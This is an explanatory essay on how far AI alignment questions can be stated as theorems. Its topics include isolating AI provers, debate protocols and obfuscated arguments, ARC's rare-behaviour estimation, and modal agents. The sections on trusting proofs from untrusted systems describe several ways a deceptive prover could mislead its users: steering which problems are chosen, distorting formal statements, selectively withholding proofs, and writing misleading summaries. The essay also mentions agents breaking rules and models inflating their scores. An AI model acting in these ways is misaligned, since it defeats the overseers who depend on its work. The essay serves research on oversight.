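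The lead may also shrink faster than past progress suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If judgement trails proof by what used to be a year of progress, the lead is now about six months, or four to nine months over METR's range. Outsiders can't examine this estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

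The period could also end for researchers outside the companies if a company decides that its strongest models are too dangerous to release and keeps them for internal use. Those researchers would then lose access to the best provers, even if the provers were safe enough for mathematics. AI agents already in use have also broken rules in ways their developers did not intend, so trust in AI systems may gradually disappear well before superintelligence.

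Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. As he describes it, the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while AI is rapidly improving itself. Much of the most important alignment research would then come from systems that nobody has good reason to trust.

### Why a proof can come from an untrusted system

If Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accept a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, even if the AI that wrote the proof was trying to deceive its users. Experimental results are harder to check. Epoch AI's researchers had to read transcripts to discover that the models had inflated their scores, and a more careful model might have left no evidence in the transcripts.

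A cautious team could itself write the definitions and the statement, run the prover on a computer that has Lean and Mathlib but no network connection, and keep only the proof. Compiling a Lean file can run code inside it, so the team would also compile the file in isolation, then pass the exported proof to checkers by different authors. The prover would have much less access than experimental research tends to need. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used the open web, an email account and rented GPUs.

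People could therefore keep using AI for proofs after it becomes too dangerous for most other research. The isolation still has to work, because checking a proof doesn't protect the computer that produced it.

### Where the protection ends

The kernel did not affect which problem the team chose. Snider says that if Claude had called the Riemann hypothesis too hard, or talked Alpöge into trying an easier problem, Alpöge would probably not have noticed. Snider means this as praise for Claude's persistence, but it also shows how easily a less cooperative system could steer its user. Alignment theorists would be easier to steer than Alpöge, because they have no famous list of problems to work from and may well ask the AI which questions look promising. A question bank that people wrote before they had reason to distrust the AI would give some protection.

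The formal statement is another weak point, because AI translations into Lean often get the meaning wrong by accident, and an untrusted system could do so on purpose. A new definition of "supervisor" has not had the expert scrutiny that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis has had. If the prover also drafted that definition, a valid proof gives little reassurance.

Some proofs show that an algorithm with a certain property exists by constructing it. The team will then want to run the algorithm, but the proof guarantees only the property in the theorem statement. An untrusted system could supply a training method that provably converges, as the team asked, but also gives the trained model some behaviour that the statement doesn't cover.

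A prover can also deliberately withhold selected proofs. Suppose a team submits 100 questions and the prover can solve each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The team should expect 10 proofs from an honest prover, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 3$. If a dishonest prover finds 10 proofs and withholds the two that would most help people supervise it, the team receives eight, which is within one standard deviation of the expected number. The team could mix in problems it knows are solvable, but this would not catch a prover that recognises which questions matter. Asking a rival company's model is a better test, and the two independent proofs of VP ≠ VNP suggest that comparably strong systems exist. This test would fail if both systems had the same reason to withhold proofs.

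Finally, there is the explanation that comes with the proof. Irving points out that models, like people, often guess an answer and then write a convincing rationalisation. Lean rejects a faulty step in a proof, but it ignores comments and summaries. Suppose a prover shows that if a fraction f of the steps in an argument are flawed, a supervisor who checks k steps at random finds a flaw with probability at least

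$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If a tenth of an argument's steps are flawed, checking 30 steps at random finds a flaw about 96% of the time. The prover summarizes this as "checking 30 steps catches 96% of bad arguments." The theorem is true, but the summary omits the assumption that a tenth of the steps are flawed. If a dishonest AI writes a 1,000-step argument with a single flaw, checking 30 steps at random finds it only 3% of the time.

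## Which questions about supervising and explaining AI can be stated as theorems?

Researchers have stated parts of debate, a method of scalable oversight, as theorems. A supervisor who checks steps at random will usually miss a single flaw in a long argument, so debate gives a second AI a reason to find the flaw and point it out. Researchers have also made some progress on stating the problem of predicting a neural network's behavior from its structure, without first observing that behavior.

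### Debate between perfect players

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both systems see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers would train the systems by having them play against each other. After training, they would need only the opening answers.

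In one example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, in which each side made its best move, rather than every argument about every destination. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Whether that holds for real debaters and judges is an empirical question, but Irving and colleagues proved a result about an idealised version.

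They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. The questions that H can settle depend on how long the debaters talk:

- If H answers a question q alone, it can settle the problems in the class P.
- If one AI may offer evidence x, the answer is yes when $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. This gives NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check.
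- If a second AI may reply with y, the condition becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, which covers more problems still.
- If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

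A debate about counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes below 8, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the range from 8 to 15. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the range from 12 to 15. She claims one prime among 12 and 13 and another among 14 and 15. Bob challenges 14 and 15, Alice has to call one of them prime, and the judge checks that number. With numbers of up to 100 binary digits, a full count would cover $2^{100}$ numbers, but the debate would take only about 100 rounds.

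The theorem's proof is two sentences long, because a textbook result already describes PSPACE by alternating "there exists" and "for all" in this way. An automated prover would have saved Irving and colleagues almost no time. Their contribution was to find a definition of debate that fits the textbook result.

The definition assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies.

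### Debaters with limited computing power

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed the assumption of unlimited computing power in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest AI should not need much more computation than solving the problem takes, and that the number of questions to the human should stay constant as the problem grows.

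*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about this work, uses the example of a researcher who wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps students learn. Parts of the job need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has clear methodological flaws. The protocol is short:

1. Alice carries out the whole analysis and writes down every step, predicting what a human would say wherever the plan needs a judgement.
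2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a human at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Every step passes if Alice is honest, and if she has lied, Bob can find the lie by redoing the work, which takes him about as much effort as it took her. Real people are inconsistent, so the main theorem also covers an oracle that answers yes with some probability. Alice then predicts that probability, and if Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks the human several times. Irving's Lean project, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, proves this version. A second AI may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar protocols in which a single AI convinces the judge.

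The protocol's weakness is that Alice must write out the entire argument in steps that a human can judge. Suppose she solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which relies on an intuition that takes another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument then has a million steps. A simple form of recursive debate would reduce this to 2,000 steps, but it fails. In this version, Alice writes only her own 1,000 steps, Bob challenges one, and Alice expands that one into 1,000 smaller steps.

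### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how they discovered the failure in experiments, many on physics questions, with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters used many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. To counter ambiguous wording, for example, they introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can ask what a statement meant and whoever answers does not know which part of the argument the debate has moved to. There was one trick that they found no rule to stop.

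The dishonest debater starts with a wrong answer. She picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and supports her answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false premises to support nearly anything. Neither she nor her opponent knows which premises are false.

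The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument, and honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments that had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be right. If 30 steps each had an independent 96% chance of being right, they would all be right with probability $0.96^{30}$, or 29%. A judge who knows little physics would therefore have to distinguish 96% from nearly 100%.

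Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These conclusions have proofs short enough for a polynomial-time checker to verify, possibly using random numbers. Researchers believe MA is far smaller than PSPACE.

The problem of obfuscated arguments has a fairly clean formal version. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, can both work out the answer to a question x. Alice breaks x into subclaims $y_1,\dots,y_q$ and gives answers $z_1,\dots,z_q$ that together imply the wrong answer to x. The argument is obfuscated if exactly one $z_i$ is wrong and neither debater can feasibly find out which. If Bob has to guess, he picks the flawed branch with probability 1/q in each round. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, he catches Alice about once in 100,000 debates.

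For example, fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. Alice can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that she is lying, but Bob would have to factor the number to identify a range that does.

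One attempted repair lets Bob test whether Alice can solve subproblems of this kind. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he chose and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy wrongly claims that a range has no factor, Bob can prove the claim false. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, where making up a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. The repair therefore needs some restriction on the subproblems, and finding a suitable one is still an open problem. AI provers could help by searching for counterexamples to each restriction that a theorist suggests.

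### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. A round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
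2. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true.
3. The protocol compares what this distribution implies about the current claim with the probability Bob gave it earlier. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
4. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, where the stakes are higher.

In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice also receives a small reward at the start that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

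In the factoring example, Bob says that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim is then 90% likely to be true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. This matches his initial estimate that the number isn't prime, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She can continue with any range, but she doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average she can't tell whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

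A dishonest Bob could abuse this freedom. Suppose Alice gives a correct argument that depends on 100 subclaims all being true. Bob says that exactly one of them is false, but that he doesn't know which. The probability he gives each subclaim is then off by only 1%, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion. To exclude this, the theorem requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each subclaim differs from the truth with probability at most $\epsilon$. Alice's argument has $\rho = 100$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with an argument that relies on a majority of scientific studies. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho = 4$, however many studies there are.

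The main theorem has two parts. For a debate with d levels of subclaims, they are roughly these:

- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that may come up, and her argument is $\rho$-stable. Then she has an honest strategy with an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's there is a reply for Bob that holds her average payoff to at most $\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, where $\eta$ is an error term that shrinks as Bob does more computation.

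Honesty therefore earns a higher reward on average. A second theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. If the conditions for completeness hold on nearly all questions, then at every approximate equilibrium Alice answers more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of questions correctly, where $\epsilon$ is now a small number that sets how strict the conditions are. Soundness does not require stability, so an honest Bob can still defeat an obfuscated argument. However, the protocol also rejects true answers when Alice knows only unstable arguments for them.

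Barnes had always considered this the hard part. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, which summarises the first version, she praised the formalisation but said that it did not solve her original examples. A judge can always avoid deception by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes wanted a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument when the debaters would know where any flaw was. Such a protocol would help with mathematical proofs, which tend to fail if any step fails. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the debaters for Lean proofs instead.

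The amount of computation is another concern. The theorem lets Bob use a circuit of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

where n is the length of the question and each gate may call Alice. With ten subclaims per round, $2^{3q}$ is about a billion. Three subclaims per round are much cheaper, but with five levels, $\rho = 2$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, the error term has to be $\eta = 0.01/2^6$. The expression then comes to about 1.6 trillion times n, before the constant that the O hides. This is an upper bound, and a much smaller Bob may do just as well. The proof doesn't provide a way to find him, however. It constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that he exists, but nobody could run it. Whether ordinary training would find him is a separate question, and Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report experiments in which the debaters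 settled into degenerate strategies instead.

The theorem also assumes that human judgement is right at the last step and that Bob has access to whatever Alice knows. Irving wrote in the same discussion that if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob, she may be able to hide flaws from him. Even an honest debate can cause harm by revealing information that it shouldn't, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out.

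A better theorem would therefore give developers only part of what they need. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of four ingredients needed to show that training rewards the right behaviour. The other three are debate itself, guarantees that the model explores enough during training, and good human input. On the other hand, a proof that no protocol can handle unstable arguments would give researchers reason to stop looking for one and to find out how many important questions have stable arguments.

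The history of this theorem is a good argument for formal proof. The first preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected the definition, and the paper credits no AI system with the repair. A month before the preprint, *Outcome indistinguishability* (Irving, 2025) had announced a Lean proof of an algorithm closely related to the one that constructs Bob, but that proof did not cover completeness, the half of the theorem where stability matters. An attempt to formalise completeness as well would probably have failed at the faulty step.

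### Predicting rare behaviour

Debate is less useful against a model that fails catastrophically on one input in a billion and behaves well on the rest. A developer who tests a million inputs has only a 0.1% chance of seeing such a failure, but the model may handle billions of requests after release. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to watch training, record structure as it forms in the weights, use that structure to improve the estimate, and train the model until the estimate is low enough.

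For example, suppose a toy network adds up 100 internal quantities, each with a standard normal distribution, and does something catastrophic if the sum exceeds 60. If the quantities are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of 10, so 60 is six standard deviations above the mean and the probability of exceeding it is about one in a billion. A person can work this out in a minute, while sampling would take about a billion runs to produce one example. But if the weights make all 100 quantities always equal, the sum exceeds 60 whenever a single quantity exceeds 0.6, which happens 27% of the time.

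A heuristic estimator is meant to presume that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, and then to revise its estimate. The explanation that points out the connection is called a heuristic argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defined such estimators and posed the problem of finding a formal system that captures as many convincing heuristic arguments as possible. Mathematicians have long had formal systems for proofs, which is why a program like Lean can check them, but nobody has a comparable system for heuristic arguments.

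ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it never relies on unseen behaviour resembling seen behaviour. In ARC's example, each whole number up to $2^{30}$, roughly a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 numbers are checked and their scores add up to 50, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 0.05. A mechanistic estimator treats the unchecked scores as averaging zero, whatever the checked ones are, so its estimate is $50/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000005. ARC noted that the Riemann hypothesis would support treating the unchecked scores this way. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis therefore helps justify this, because the hypothesis implies that over long ranges the total stays nearly as small as it would if the scores were coin flips.

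The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the matching sampling principle as a broader goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The principle is a conjecture that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator at least as good as random sampling, on average over random weights. ARC admits it has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so the general principle isn't a formal statement.

Some specific questions about explaining neural networks can be stated as theorems. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, ARC has an algorithm that uses the weights to estimate the average output on normally distributed inputs more efficiently than sampling. It calculates the mean, variance and further measures of shape for one layer, then uses them to calculate the same quantities for the next. A theorist can ask for an algorithm that matches this accuracy and speed on transformers,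 the networks behind language models, without defining "mechanistic". ARC describes this work as easy to divide among many people, which also makes it suitable for a question bank.

Random weights are the easy case because a trained network has structure, and ARC writes that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about using structure. ARC's Jacob Hilton reports some practical progress with language models in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, where methods that look inside a model beat naive sampling. Another part of the plan is to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. ARC says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, so a prover can't work on it yet.

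### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan makes sense only if surprising behaviour has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect somebody to be able to explain why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a formal conjecture about circuits.

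The circuits are reversible, which means that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. C has the property P(C) if no input whose last n bits are all zero gives an output whose last n bits are all zero. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that

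1. whenever P(C) holds, some π of length polynomial in the size of C gives V(C, π) = 1; and
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

In the smallest case, n = 1, the circuit acts on three bits. Suppose it flips each bit. The inputs ending in zero are 000, 010, 100 and 110, and their outputs are 111, 101, 011 and 001. None of these ends in zero, so P(C) holds. The advice could be that every wire has a NOT gate, which V can check quickly for a circuit of any size. A random permutation of the eight strings would have the property with probability 1/70.

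For larger n, the property becomes an absurd coincidence. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving an output that does too. The probability that none does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For n = 10, this is about $10^{-445}$. ARC therefore expects any circuit with the property to have some structure that explains it. According to ARC's Eric Neyman, small circuits with the property have very obvious structure.

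ARC rejected earlier versions of the conjecture. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But V could try a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without any explanation of the circuit. ARC acknowledges that a clever trick might make the current version trivial too.

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture, with or without AI. It is also a worse target for a prover than it looks from its short statement. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some huge circuit has the property by chance. If Lean accepted a proof, ARC should therefore first look for a trick in V.

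The conjecture would also be very hard to refute. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, and not only 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists don't believe. It would mean that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. NP = coNP would also imply the actual conjecture, as long as at least 99% of random circuits lack the property. So refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, unless random circuits turn out to have the property surprisingly often. In that case, Hilton says, ARC would have to abandon the conjecture, because the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

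Smaller questions are more promising. A theorist could propose a particular V and ask a prover for a circuit that has the property but for which no short advice works. Or the prover could try to refute the conjecture under a standard cryptographic assumption. ARC writes that if it saw a convincing refutation, it might lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

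### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was about how long 3-SAT takes to solve, has little effect on these results. The 2018 theorem and the theorem on prover-estimator debate don't assume that any problem is hard, and the latter only compares Bob's computation with Alice's. The factoring example assumes that factoring is hard, but the hypothesis never supported that assumption, because the best known factoring methods were already much faster than exponential.

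The no-coincidence conjecture depends on a different assumption, that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help check the property either, because it is slower than trying every relevant input, which takes $2^{2n}$ runs of the circuit. ARC's random circuits have $n^3$ gates, so translating one into 3-SAT gives at least roughly $n^3$ variables, which makes the new algorithm's exponent far larger than $2n$.

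Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether Bob needs such a large circuit when arguments are stable. This open question has become harder to approach because researchers can no longer assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger variant, as they often do to prove lower bounds of this kind. They could still try to prove that Bob needs many calls to an oracle, which requires no assumption about 3-SAT.

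## Which questions about learning and goal-directed agents can be stated as theorems?

In debate, a judge decides between two AI systems. Alignment researchers also study what two programs will do without a judge if they can read each other's source code. For one large class of programs, a computer can already work out the answer in every case.

### Programs that prove things about each other

The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In this version, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This is very fragile, since, as *Parametric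 Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a sturdier program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. PA is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe programs and proofs. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

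Löb's theorem, from 1955, settles the question. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "PA proves $\varphi$". The theorem is that

$$\text{if PA proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then PA proves } \varphi.$$

By Löb's theorem, PA proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ only when it also proves $\varphi$, even though the formula just means that $\varphi$ is true if it has a proof in PA.

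Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA can carry out the following argument up to step 4:

1. By the definition of FairBot, $\Box B \rightarrow A$ and $\Box A \rightarrow B$.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true: $(\Box A \land \Box B) \rightarrow (A \land B)$.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each: $\Box(A \land B) \rightarrow (\Box A \land \Box B)$.
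4. Steps 2 and 3 together give $\Box(A \land B) \rightarrow (A \land B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $A \land B$.

Both FairBots therefore have the proof they need and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents the same argument in terms of a Nash equilibrium. A player who submits a program that defects against FairBot gets only 1.

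FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it would do better by defecting. PrudentBot fixes this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. It searches for this second proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

Barasz and colleagues call such programs modal agents. Their choices depend only on whether certain statements about their opponents' choices have proofs. Provability logic, the logic of the symbol $\Box$, reduces any match between two modal agents to a formula with no unknowns left in it. A computer can evaluate the formula on levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, $\Box\varphi$ counts as true if $\varphi$ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so there $\Box\varphi$ is always true. After finitely many levels the answer stops changing,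 and the final value is what the agent really does. Here are the moves of the agent named first (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
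| PrudentBot without PA+1, against its copy | C | D | D | D |

For example, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 because everything counts as provable there. At level 1 it defects, because it would cooperate only if DefectBot had cooperated at level 0, and DefectBot never cooperates. PrudentBot needs the stronger axioms because, as the last row shows, it no longer cooperates with itself if it looks for both proofs in PA.

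Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program that works this way. Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, but a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

The main proof is five lines long, but finding the definitions took decades. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. In the 1980s, game theorists began to model players as programs that can inspect each other. Vladimir Slepnev proved the FairBot result in an unpublished draft. LaVictoire writes in his announcement of the paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, that it came out of discussions on the forum LessWrong and a workshop in April 2013.

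This area still mainly lacks a definition of what makes one modal agent better than another. No program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent can be designed to punish any behavior. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues ask for a notion of optimality that is neither trivial nor impossible to satisfy, but they don't have one. They also left out, because of its length, a proof that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with some slow-moving variants of FairBot. A current prover could probably supply that proof.

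### Regret, and two ways for it to fail

Modal agents start with a complete description of their opponent, whereas most agents have to learn about the world while acting in it. In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy aims to develop a mathematical theory of such agents. She wants to prove that particular AI designs are aligned under stated assumptions, much as cryptographers prove protocols secure. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 overview, describes many open problems that people could work on in parallel, but few people have worked on them. Her funding request to hire a third researcher, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, raised nothing. In it, she described a team of two that had spent about $400,000 in the previous year.

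The agenda's usual measure of learning is regret, the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. If an agent's regret after T rounds is at most $\sqrt{T}$, it has lost at most 100 units of reward after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and at most 0.001 per round after a million rounds. A theorem that regret grows more slowly than T therefore means that the agent eventually does about as well as if it had known the truth from the start.

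No such theorem is possible if a single mistake can be permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per round. Over $T$ rounds, an agent that picks the first action with probability $p$ has an expected regret of $(1-p)T$ if that action is the good one and $pT$ if it is the bad one. The larger of these is at least $T/2$ for every $p$.

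Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks can grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, if what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. Kosoy had earlier proved a similar result for a finite number of states. The newer theorem allows infinitely many, but its regret bound grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where n is the dimension of the state space. With n = 10, and ignoring constants, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 per step only after $10^{22}$ steps. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it is far from guaranteeing that a robot would learn safely in practice.

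Regret bounds also fail when the agent's hypotheses leave out the true world. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of an agent that assumes it is watching a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, it puts the probability of heads on the next flip at $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After seven flips, the agent has seen five heads and assigns heads a probability of 2/3, but the next eight flips are all tails. It then assigns tails a probability of about 65%, but the next 16 flips are all heads, and this pattern of errors continues however much data the agent sees.

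No hypothesis that a real-world agent can compute with will describe the whole world exactly, because the world contains the agent and may contain other agents at least as complicated.

### What infra-Bayesianism changes

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis describe the world only in part. For example, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) considers a car. Physics limits where the car can be a second from now, but an agent may not want to assume anything about the driver. Its hypothesis can then be the set of positions that physics allows. In the general theory, a hypothesis assigns to each action a convex set of probability distributions, and the agent judges the action by its lowest expected reward over that set.

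A betting game shows how an infra-Bayesian differs from an ordinary Bayesian. There are two independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A bettor wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one, so the bet looks favourable. But Omega chooses which question to ask, and can predict both the bettor's answers and the truth. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian who assumes that his answers have no influence on the truth, accepts. Three quarters of the time, he would get at least one question wrong, and Omega can choose that one. He loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose. In the worst case she expects to lose money whichever answers she gives, so she declines.

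The definition of regret has to change too. If the true hypothesis is $h^*$, the best value that an agent can guarantee in each round is

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)],$$

where x is an action, y is the outcome and r is the reward. Regret is now $T V^*$ minus the total expected reward. Suppose one action always pays 0.4, and all the agent could know about another is that it pays somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9. An agent that earns 0.4 has no regret, even if the other action would have paid 0.9 all along.

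*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents in small simulated worlds where one action may be a trap. The infra-Bayesian agent did better when the Bayesian agent started with the wrong prior, but its caution led to much higher regret in fairly safe worlds. Infra-Bayesianism also doesn't remove the problem of permanent mistakes, which Kosoy's overview treats separately.

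### An open problem ready for a prover

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, leave open a question that needs no new definitions. An agent plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions. For each state and action, the true hypothesis gives a convex set of distributions over what happens next. At every step nature picks any distribution from the set, and its picks may depend on the whole history. Let $V^*$ be the highest expected reward per episode that a policy can guarantee. Is there an algorithm that doesn't know these sets in advance, runs in polynomial time, and always has

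$$T V^* - \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] \le \tilde{O}\big(\mathrm{poly}(H,S,A)\sqrt{T}\big)?$$

The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm achieves regret of this size but isn't efficient. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) treats the closely related case of a game against a hidden opponent, and its method achieves $\sqrt{T}$ regret only if the opponent doesn't change its behaviour too much. In November, *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction, but its algorithm keeps a list of up to $(HT+1)^S$ candidate predictions. With 10 steps, 1,000 episodes and 10 states, that can be about $10^{40}$ candidates. The efficient version still lacks a proof.

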